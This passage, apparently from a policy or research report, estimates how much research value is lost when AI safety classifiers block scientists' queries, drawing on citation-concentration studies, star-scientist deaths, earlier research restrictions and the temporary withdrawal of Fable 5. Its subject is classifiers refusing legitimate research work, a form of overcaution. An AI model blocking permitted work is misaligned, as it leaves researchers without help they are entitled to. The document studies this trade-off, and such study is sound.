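Measures closer to the value of research tend to be more concentrated. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, examined more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only about 150,000 of them, or 1%, published in all 16 years. Their names were on 42% of all papers and 87% of papers with more than 1,000 citations. Both figures describe the same people, so the higher share of highly cited papers can't come from a change of sample.

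*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) followed about 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The most-cited 1% of scientists received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. Collaboration also grew over this period, and the number of co-authored papers rose more for the top 1% than for other scientists. Part of the increase in their citation share may therefore come from co-authoring more papers rather than from contributing more individually.

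Popular claims often suggest much higher concentration. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) mentions the claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations over their careers than the other 90%, and warns that people often oversell such differences. The claim is ambiguous. If the top 10% together get five times as many citations as everyone else combined, they hold 83% of the total. If the average scientist in the top 10% gets five times as many as the average scientist outside it, the top 10% hold only 36%.

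Economic returns vary the most. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight datasets on inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10% of cases earned 48% to 93% of the returns, depending on the dataset. For comparison, the averages and standard deviations from O'Boyle and Aguinis imply that the top 10% of virologists published at most 48% of the articles.

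Working out the share of the top 1% of inventions from these figures requires assuming a distribution. The table gives both a lognormal and a power law that match the top 10%.

| What is divided | Among whom or what | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in leading virology journals | Researchers | At most 14% |
| Citations to papers from 1981 | Papers | About 17% |
| Citations in 2000 | Scientists | 14% |
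| Citations in 2015 | Scientists | 21% |
| Returns, least concentrated dataset | Inventions | 14% (lognormal) or 23% (power law) |
| Returns, most concentrated dataset | Inventions | 67% (lognormal) or 86% (power law) |

The two distributions' estimates differ more for smaller groups of top inventions. In the least concentrated dataset, the top 0.1% of inventions would earn 3% of the returns under the lognormal and 11% under the power law. In the most concentrated one, they would earn 37% and 80%, respectively.

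The rows cover different populations, so the table can't show exactly how much concentration increases from one measure to the next. Returns also measure only what owners earned, which may be small compared with what an invention was worth to everyone else. And an invention's value doesn't show how much each query contributed to it. A drug that earns billions may depend on thousands of routine questions, none of them decisive, or on one question that suggested the right molecule.

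### Credit and contribution

Authorship shows who received credit, which may differ from who did the work. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for each article, regardless of name order. Suppose a professor has ten students, each of whom writes one paper a year and adds the professor's name. The professor then has ten papers and each student has one, so one person in 11 holds half of the authorships. Splitting the credit for each paper equally between its two authors would still give the professor half.

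If the students did most of the work, they probably also sent most of the queries to an AI model. The laboratory might then lose almost nothing if a classifier blocked the professor, but a tenth of its papers if the classifier blocked a student. Statistics on famous scientists can therefore make research look more dependent on a few users than it is.

Large teams distort the figures in a similar way. Ioannidis and colleagues' 87% is the share of highly cited papers with at least one author from the continuously publishing core. Even if the core were a random 1% of scientists, about 10% of papers with ten randomly chosen authors would include at least one core member. The actual share is much higher, so the core is clearly unusual, but its members did not write 87% of the highly cited papers by themselves.

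Citations are also a flawed measure of contribution because famous researchers attract more of them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. If two groups publish equally good methods and readers cite the better-known group, the groups' citation counts will differ far more than their contributions. Science might also have lost little if the better-known group had stopped work, since the other group's method was just as good.

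Contribution could also be more concentrated than credit. A technician who solves the problem that held up a project may get one authorship among 20, or none. We can't tell from the available counts which error is larger, so it would be a mistake to treat the top researchers' share of papers or citations as the share of value that a classifier could destroy.

### How concentrated AI use is

AI developers publish less about how use is distributed than bibliometricians do about papers. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, mostly classifies conversations by task and place. In the January 2026 report, the ten most common work tasks, out of more than 3,000 that appeared, made up 24% of the conversations sampled on Claude.ai. Use is therefore concentrated in certain kinds of work, including software, which is prominent, but this figure doesn't measure how concentrated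 use is among people.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, reports that about 700 million weekly users sent around 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That average would be the same whether nearly everyone sent about 26 messages or a small minority sent most of them.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) gives some evidence of how much use varies among employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT. Workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median worker, and for coding the ratio was 17. If messages per worker follow a lognormal distribution, the top 1% of workers would send about 11% of all messages and 27% of coding messages. By this rough estimate, AI use at work is about as concentrated as papers or citations, and AI use for coding is more concentrated.

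AI use varied less between firms than between workers. Firms at the 95th percentile sent about twice as many messages per employee with access as the median firm. But a firm's total use also depends on its size, so a few very large customers could still account for much of the traffic.

Spending is a better measure of AI use than message counts, because a single message can now start an agent that works for hours. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about 3,600 times the daily cost of a $20-a-month subscription. The median doesn't show how much more the top half used, or what share of the total the heaviest users accounted for. OpenAI's researchers also have unusually easy access to computing power, so their use is a poor guide to a university biologist's.

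It isn't known whether the heaviest users are also the most productive researchers. In OpenAI's enterprise report, heavy users said AI saved them more than ten hours a week, while the typical user reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. These are workers' own estimates, and they don't measure the value of what people did with that time.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao et al., 2026) found that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may have made these scientists more productive, or productive scientists may have adopted it sooner. Much of the AI in the study was specialised machine learning from before chatbots. The study also compared users with non-users, so it provides little evidence on whether someone who sends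 10,000 queries produces more than someone who sends 100.

When a classifier mainly flags the top scientists, a count of flagged requests can understate or overstate the loss, depending on how those scientists' share of requests compares with their share of the value. Suppose the top 1% of scientists produce 20% of the value that comes from using a model. If they also send 20% of the requests, their average request is worth the same as anyone else's. If they send only 1% of the requests, each of theirs is worth about 25 times as much as another scientist's. If they send half, because they run large numbers of agents on routine analysis, each is worth only a quarter as much.

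## Whether the most productive researchers lose the most

The scientists who produce most of a field's value don't necessarily lose the most when a classifier blocks their requests. A researcher's loss depends on how much they produce, how much of that output relies on flagged requests, and what share of those requests' value is lost when they are blocked. Paper and citation counts measure only the first of these.

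Suppose the top 1% of scientists produce 20% of the value of research. The table shows how their share of the total loss depends on what fraction of their output they lose and what fraction the other 99% lose.

| Output lost by the top 1% | Output lost by everyone else | Top 1%'s share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% |

If the top scientists rely less on the model or replace it more easily, as in the first row, most of the loss falls on everyone else. The average top scientist still loses about eight times as much as the average colleague, because top scientists produce much more.

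Exempting the top 1% of researchers from the classifier would therefore prevent 8% to 43% of the loss in these examples. But the developer would have to identify them before they made their discoveries.

### How well a past record predicts the next discovery

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined when scientists publish their most influential work in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They reconstructed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from first to last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

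Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. It concerns the order of a scientist's papers, not the scientist's age. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but changes in how much they published fully explained this. When Sinatra and colleagues kept the publication dates and shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the most-cited papers still peaked at the same point in the physicists' careers.

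Even under this rule, some scientists are more likely than others to write a highly cited paper. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, so prolific authors have bigger hits only because they write more papers. The model failed because physicists whose other papers did well also had much bigger hits. They instead proposed that a paper's citations equal Q × p, where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper, and Q is constant for each scientist. Over a career of 100 papers, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for their most-cited paper, and a scientist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250.

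Q is calculated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so one lucky paper barely changes it. Q was also fairly stable. For 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

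Luck matters more than Q, which weakens the case these results seem to make for exempting people with strong records. In the fitted model, the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for about 18% of the variation between papers. If all scientists wrote the same number of papers, the 10% with the highest Q would write about 44% of the most-cited 1% of papers. Exempting them would protect over four times as many top papers as exempting a random 10%, but more than half of the top papers would still come from people without an exemption.

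A developer would do worse in practice, because it would have to estimate Q from a limited record. If it had only five papers per scientist, the 10% with the highest estimates would write about 32% of the top papers. If it waited for a longer record, its estimates would improve, but it would miss early discoveries. A scientist who will write 50 papers has a 40% chance of publishing the most-cited one among the first 20.

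Later research has qualified the random-impact rule. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a larger sample of 20,040 scientists. Each scientist's three most-cited papers still fell at random when taken one at a time, but they tended to fall close together. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. Liu and colleagues explain this with hot streaks, periods in which a person's work is better than usual. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, which typically lasted 3.7 years and could begin at any point in the career. They didn't publish more papers during a streak. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) reports the same clustering in Scopus, another database of publications.

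Hot streaks make recent work a better guide than a lifetime total, but they also make delay more harmful. The five months that biologists waited before they could apply for Mythos 5.2 are 11% of a typical streak. A developer that judged scientists by citations would be even slower, because citations take years to accumulate, and it might not notice a streak until it had ended.

There are other exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the timing of the most-cited paper is not random among faculty whose careers were aligned by the year of tenure, though it is random in all the study's comparison samples. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) reports that the timing of a scientist's most disruptive paper, meaning the one that did most to replace earlier work in later papers' citations, is also not entirely random.

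A more basic dispute is about what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but concede that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected education, institution or something else. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that talent isn't needed to explain the results. In Simkin's model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy other references from those papers' lists, so papers that already have citations collect more. An upgraded version of this model gives results similar to those that led Sinatra and colleagues to propose Q.

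This dispute affects whether developers should exempt scientists with a high Q. If Q reflects skill, exempting them gives the model to people who will use it well. If Q mostly reflects the Matthew effect, exempting them may benefit science no more than exempting someone else.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate permanent advantages from temporary ones among programmers. They measured a project's impact by how many other software packages came to depend on it. A permanent advantage should give even projects far apart in a person's career similar impact, but if one success helps only the next few projects, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. In about 14,000 careers, only about a fifth of the persistence in impact was permanent, and the rest faded. The timing of a programmer's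 biggest success was close to random, though slightly more likely to be early in the career.

Software packages differ from scientific papers, and most of the projects had no measurable impact, which tends to make the permanent part look smaller. Still, these results suggest that a developer that exempts people from its classifiers based on their track record should review the list often and offer another way to qualify for people who don't have a record yet.

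### Whether other scientists fill the gap

When a leading scientist loses a tool, the work of close colleagues may suffer too, or someone else may make the discovery that the scientist would have made. Studies of scientists who died while still active give some evidence on both possibilities.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; journal version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They compared the change in each collaborator's output with that of a similar coauthor of a star who was still alive, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The collaborators' output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so the combined loss per star was roughly the output of two to four coauthors.

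Azoulay and colleagues think the collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 12% of their output, while those at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Collaborators of stars with close ties to the main US funder of medical research didn't lose more either. But they couldn't rule out every explanation based on influence, such as a star's sway over journal editors.

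Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied what happened to the subfields of 452 star scientists after they died, defining a subfield as a group of papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to similar subfields whose star had survived. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The second group was much larger, so its extra papers fully made up for the fall within five years.

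The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and many of their papers were important. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter showed no clear change. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since most entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer entered where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

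These two studies are compatible because the first measures each collaborator's output, while the second measures output by topic. A collaborator can permanently lose 8% of their output while the field loses nothing. The 20.7% fall in the second study is larger partly because it covers only papers in the star's subfields, so a collaborator who moved to another subject would count as a loss there but not in the first study.

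How much a field loses depends on whether the developer blocks a person or a topic. If OpenAI suspends one laboratory's access, other laboratories can still use the model for the same problem, and the field may lose little. If a classifier blocks virology, it also blocks newcomers to the field. They could still use other tools, but so could the researchers who were already there.

The second study's findings may be too optimistic even for a block on one person. A star who has lost access to a model still runs a laboratory and still deters outsiders, so the block doesn't create the opening that a death does. But a classifier takes away only the part of a scientist's work that depended on the model, while a death ends all of it. If a star loses a tenth of their output, their collaborators would probably lose much less than 5–8% of theirs.

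### Who gains most from AI

The people who gain most from a model also have the most to lose when a classifier blocks it, and in customer support those people were novices. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15% on average and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but their work got slightly worse. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on methods that the best agents already knew.

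The pattern is similar in programming. Ibrahim and Zaki cite three field experiments at companies, where developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks and the gains were concentrated among the less experienced. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than current agents, so the slowdown probably no longer applies.

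Stronger performers gained more in at least one experiment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. The average effect was about zero, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups got advice of similar quality, but the weaker performers seem to have asked about harder problems.

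Scientists, like the business owners in the Kenyan experiment, have to choose what to ask the model and judge whether the answer is good, while call centre agents can often use a suggested reply as it stands. Top scientists may be better at both choosing and judging, but they also work on problems where the model has fewer examples of good answers to learn from, which could reduce their gains.

The best-known evidence on scientists comes from a paper that MIT has disavowed. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the top materials scientists at a large company while barely helping the bottom third. This would have strongly supported the idea that the best researchers lose the most. In May 2025, however, MIT announced that it had no confidence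 in the data or the results and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper's figures are unusable as evidence, including where later articles repeat them.

Short experiments also can't show whether AI changes who succeeds over a career. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same programmers before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI mainly helped people who already had an advantage, the permanent part of success should have grown. It did grow, but by about as much as it had in an earlier group that simply got older. The difference was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.23), so the data are consistent with a moderate shift in either direction. The data also end in September 2025, before most of the recent progress in agents.

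Even if AI helps novices by a larger percentage, whether they bear most of the total loss also depends on how much each scientist produces and how many novices there are. Suppose a novice produces 1 unit of output and a leading scientist produces 10, and a classifier reduces the novice's output by 30% and the leading scientist's by 5%. The leading scientist loses 0.5 units and the novice loses 0.3. But if there are 20 novices for each leading scientist, the novices together lose 6 units, 12 times as much as the leading scientist.

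### What happened after earlier restrictions

Governments have restricted scientists' access to money and materials before. These cases give some idea of who recovers and how quickly.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate how much follow-on research US scientists would have published without the policy, and found that actual output was 35–40% lower. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and US research then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad drove the recovery, probably because they had better access to other funding and to foreign cell lines.

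The most productive researchers may therefore lose a lot at first and then recover sooner than others. The same could happen with AI. A well-funded laboratory can pay for several models, run an open-weight model on its own computers or apply for trusted access, while a small one may have only the fallback. If so, researchers outside the leading institutions would have the most lasting losses.

Rules on dangerous pathogens hindered research in a less visible way. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government tightened controls on who could possess such pathogens and how they had to handle them. Dias and colleagues (2010) examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new rules. The number of papers and authors grew, and work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, though some had feared it would. But the number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell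 to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. Anthrax and Ebola authors also left their field faster than authors who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

Counting papers alone would have suggested that the controls did no harm. But the fall in papers per dollar probably overstates the harm, because governments were greatly increasing biodefence funding at the time, and a field that suddenly gets much more money often spends it less efficiently. Similarly, if biologists' use of a model grows after its developer adds a classifier, that doesn't show the classifier did no harm, since use might have grown much more without it.

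Murray and colleagues studied the opposite change in *Of Mice and Academics*. In the late 1990s, agreements between the US National Institutes of Health and DuPont made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Research that built on these mice then increased relative to research on other engineered mice, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of new directions. The old restrictions had evidently kept scientists from starting some projects. A classifier can similarly deter researchers from projects for which they expect refusals.

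Italy's ban on ChatGPT is closer to the loss of an AI model. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first paper, which covered about 8,000 GitHub users, Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around internet blocks rose at the same time.

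In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used a larger sample of over 36,000 people and got a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Hua (2026) notes in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that the overall output of experienced programmers did not change. Novices may have improved because they had been wasting time on the poor code that chatbots often produced in 2023. If the ban did help novices, that is the reverse of what the customer support study would suggest. The result is weak evidence about who would lose most today, because the ban was short and easy to get around, and models have improved greatly since then.

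### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a newer natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

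Hua used these 19 days to measure what programmers lost. Claude Code can record which model helped write a piece of software, and some of these records are public on GitHub. Hua identified 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged within a week. Comparing how this share changed in the two groups removed the effect of anything that affected both, such as holidays.

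The loss was too small to detect. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Since developers merged more than 90% of their pull requests in every period, even a 4.3-point drop would mean they lost less than 5% of merged work. They also kept working at about the same pace, with 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards.

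Most of the developers had an easy replacement. During the withdrawal, 75% of the pull requests in Hua's main sample named Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, but Hua suspects that the weaker model could already do the tasks people usually give to agents. When Fable 5 came back, developers named it in only 27% of these pull requests, compared with 82% in its first three days. Usage limits for subscribers may explain part of that drop, and some of the early use was probably curiosity.

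Hua also looked at five upgrades from one Claude model to the next in 2026. Developers who switched merged 0.9 percentage points less of their work in the following week, a difference that could be due to chance. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the withdrawal, and its confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 0.2 points. But the developers chose when to switch, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

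In Agents' Last Exam, about a quarter of successes on diverted tasks were lost. By comparison, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an upper limit of 8, for a pull request that actually used Fable 5. Fable 5 failed most tasks in Agents' Last Exam, while Hua's developers succeeded nearly every time, so the loss fraction may be close to zero for ordinary programming and much higher for the hardest work.

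Merge rates, like flag rates, can hide a large loss on a few valuable tasks. If one pull request in 1,000 held 40% of the total value and only Fable 5 could have produced it, losing it would have lowered the merge rate by just 0.1 percentage points, far too little for Hua to detect. A merge also doesn't show that the code is good. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% had been merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

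Hua did not report separate results for the most productive developers, but did estimate the gain from Fable 5 using two sets of weights. The main estimate, 1.4 points, counts every pull request equally, so prolific developers have more influence on it. Counting every developer equally raised the estimate to 3.7 points. If that difference were real, the most prolific developers would have lost less than typical ones, but it could easily be chance, because the second estimate has a confidence interval from −5.5 to 12.9.

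In a wider sample that included pull requests with no model named, the gain was 0.5 points when Hua weighted pull requests equally and 3.6 points when Hua weighted developers equally. The 3.6-point gain was Hua's only statistically significant gain from access to Fable 5, but it is hard to attribute to the model because only 14% of the pull requests in that sample named Fable 5 in its first three days, and 2% did after its return.

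Another reason for caution is that developers lost Fable 5 after using it for only three days, so few could have reorganised their work around it. In the first study of star scientists, the effect of a death took three to four years to become statistically clear. A laboratory that had built a year-long project on a model might lose far more from a sudden withdrawal than these developers did.

We can learn even less about biologists from the withdrawal, because in Anthropic's apps Opus 4.8 would have answered most of their requests before, during and after it. A better test would compare life scientists who got access to Mythos 5.2 early with similar applicants who were still waiting. To judge who lost the most, researchers would need to follow both groups for several years and look at their most important results as well as how many papers they published.

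## Estimating what a query is worth

Hua couldn't tell whether programmers had lost a few very valuable pieces of work, because GitHub records whether developers merged a change but not what it was worth. An AI developer calculating a classifier's value-weighted loss has the same problem and has to estimate value from something it can observe or ask about, such as the price of a request, the time an answer saves, what clients pay for similar work or what experts think of the answer.

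### Price and tokens

AI developers record how many tokens each request uses and bill API customers accordingly. The bill is some evidence of value, since few customers would keep paying $50 for answers they thought were worth less, but it sets only a lower limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Subscribers also pay nothing extra for one more query until they reach a usage limit, so their payments don't show whether they value a question about a drug target more than one about dinner.

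Token counts vary more from one request to the next. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But the relationship is noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. Conversations in which Claude builds an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those in which it explains something use about a fifth as many as the median. Weighting by tokens would therefore undervalue a scientist's request for a short explanation of why an experiment failed.

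A classifier that stops a request before the model answers leaves almost no tokens to count. The developer would have to estimate how many tokens the answer would have used from similar requests that got through. If the classifier blocks nearly all professional virology, there may be no similar requests to use.

### Time saved multiplied by wages

A more ambitious method values an answer by the paid work it replaces. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed without AI and how many minutes the user spent, including time to read and check Claude's answers. Anthropic then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and took the median estimate for each task. It multiplied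 the time needed without AI by the occupation's average hourly wage.

By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. That makes an average conversation worth roughly $44. Anthropic estimated from these results that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted the savings for the chance that Claude fails at a task, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for tasks on Claude.ai and 1.0 for those on the API.

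Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates in two ways. When the researchers reworded the question, Claude gave similar answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. In a harder test, they compared Claude's estimates with the times developers had recorded for 1,000 software tasks. The correlation was 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The developers knew the code, while Claude saw only each task's title and description.

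This second test is the better guide to how the method would work on blocked requests. Anthropic instructs Claude to assess the work the assistant did, but after a refusal there is no work to assess, so Claude would have to estimate the value from the request alone.

Claude also overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated the length of long ones, which makes requests look more equal in value than they are. Taking the median for each task has the same effect, because it may give a chemist's routine calculation the same weight as one that leads to a new drug. If a classifier tends to flag the most valuable requests, both make the value-weighted loss look too small.

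For ordinary work, the method probably overstates value. METR (2026) applied it to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and found that Claude Code sped up their tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. In a small sample of one person's work, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time. Someone who would rather skip a job than spend four hours on it must value the result at less than four hours' wages. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

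Counting hours saved can understate the value of research queries. If a model suggests a molecule that a chemist would never have thought of, the hours saved have little to do with what the suggestion is worth. Anthropic acknowledges that its calculation leaves out any acceleration of science.

### What clients pay

Several benchmarks use work that has a market price or comes from well-paid sectors. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino et al., OpenAI, 2025) consists of real freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total and measures how much of that a model would have earned. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) consists of tasks based on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. A high GDPval score shows that a model can do kinds of work people are paid to do, but not how much any one task is worth.

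Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported results both ways. They collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, and recorded what each had cost. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version. The table shows the results for the first agents they tested. GPT-5 appears twice because they ran it once through a command line and once with control of a computer's screen.

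| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, screen control | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

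The public leaderboard described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks models by the share of projects they complete, but models that complete more projects don't always earn more. Grok 4 earned 27% less than GPT-5 did through the command line, despite completing more projects. With screen control, GPT-5 earned as much from two projects as Grok 4 did from five. Every agent's share of the money was smaller than its share of the projects, because the agents mostly succeeded at cheaper work.

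The ranking by dollars depends on very few projects. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $633, but some cost more than $10,000. Completing one of those would have earned nearly six times Manus's total.

Prices depend on how long a job takes and how many people can do it, as well as on how much the client benefits. Many research queries have no market price. For example, nobody on a freelance site sells advice on which of 40 proteins a biologist should test next. By contrast, the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

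### Expert ratings

A developer could ask scientists to rate the importance of a sample of requests. Funding agencies do something similar when panels score grant proposals. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared panel scores with the later output of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The relationship persisted after accounting for applicants' earlier publications, so the panels knew something that a track record did not show.

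But when Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data, they found that among grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones. Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from weaker ones on average, but they have trouble picking out the very best, which matter most if value is heavy-tailed. They would probably do worse with queries, because a query may show only a small part of a project, while a proposal describes all of it.

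Reviewers' ratings also have to be converted into amounts of value. Suppose reviewers give one request 5 out of 5 and give 100 others a 3. If each rating point counts as one unit of value, the top request accounts for less than 2% of the total. If each step up the scale means ten times as much value, it accounts for half. Reviewers could agree on every rating and still might not know which conversion is right.

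### Why payment understates the value of research

Even an accurate estimate of what an answer is worth to its user would leave out most of the value of successful research. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. On that estimate, an invention that earns its owner $1 million is worth about $45 million to society as a whole. Customers get most of the benefit because competitors copy the idea and prices fall.

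*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) uses the growth of the whole economy to estimate the return on research. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research and development, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If the research causes all of that growth, stopping it for one year would leave people 1.8% poorer in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 1.8% / 5%, or 36% of one year's GDP. Dividing 36% by 2.7% gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

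This method has the advantage of including failed projects and the benefits that one company's research brings to others, while subtracting what a company gains merely by taking business from a rival. But research takes time to pay off, and new ideas often need new machines before anyone can use them. With a delay of 20 years, which is about right for basic research but much too long for product development, the benefit falls to $4.90. If one instead assumes no delay but counts all the investment needed to put the ideas to use, it falls to $4.00. Jones and Summers also say the figure could be too low, partly because US GDP does not fully capture better health or benefits to other countries.

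These figures can correct an estimate based on time saved. If an answer saves a scientist $100 of paid time, and the scientist spends that time on more research of average quality, society gains about $400 to $1,330. This estimate may be too high because Jones and Summers calculated the average return on all research, and a little extra research could be worth less than average.

In the earlier worked example, the classifier affected 18.8% of the total value. Multiplying the value of each research query by ten raises this to 35.8%. No multiplier could raise it above 40%, because that is the share of research queries the classifier flags. A developer therefore doesn't need a precise figure for spillovers once research makes up most of the total. But a single multiplier for all research can't show which research queries matter most. A query that helps a company imitate a rival's drug would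 get the same multiplier as one that reveals how a disease works.

### Comparing the full model with the next best option

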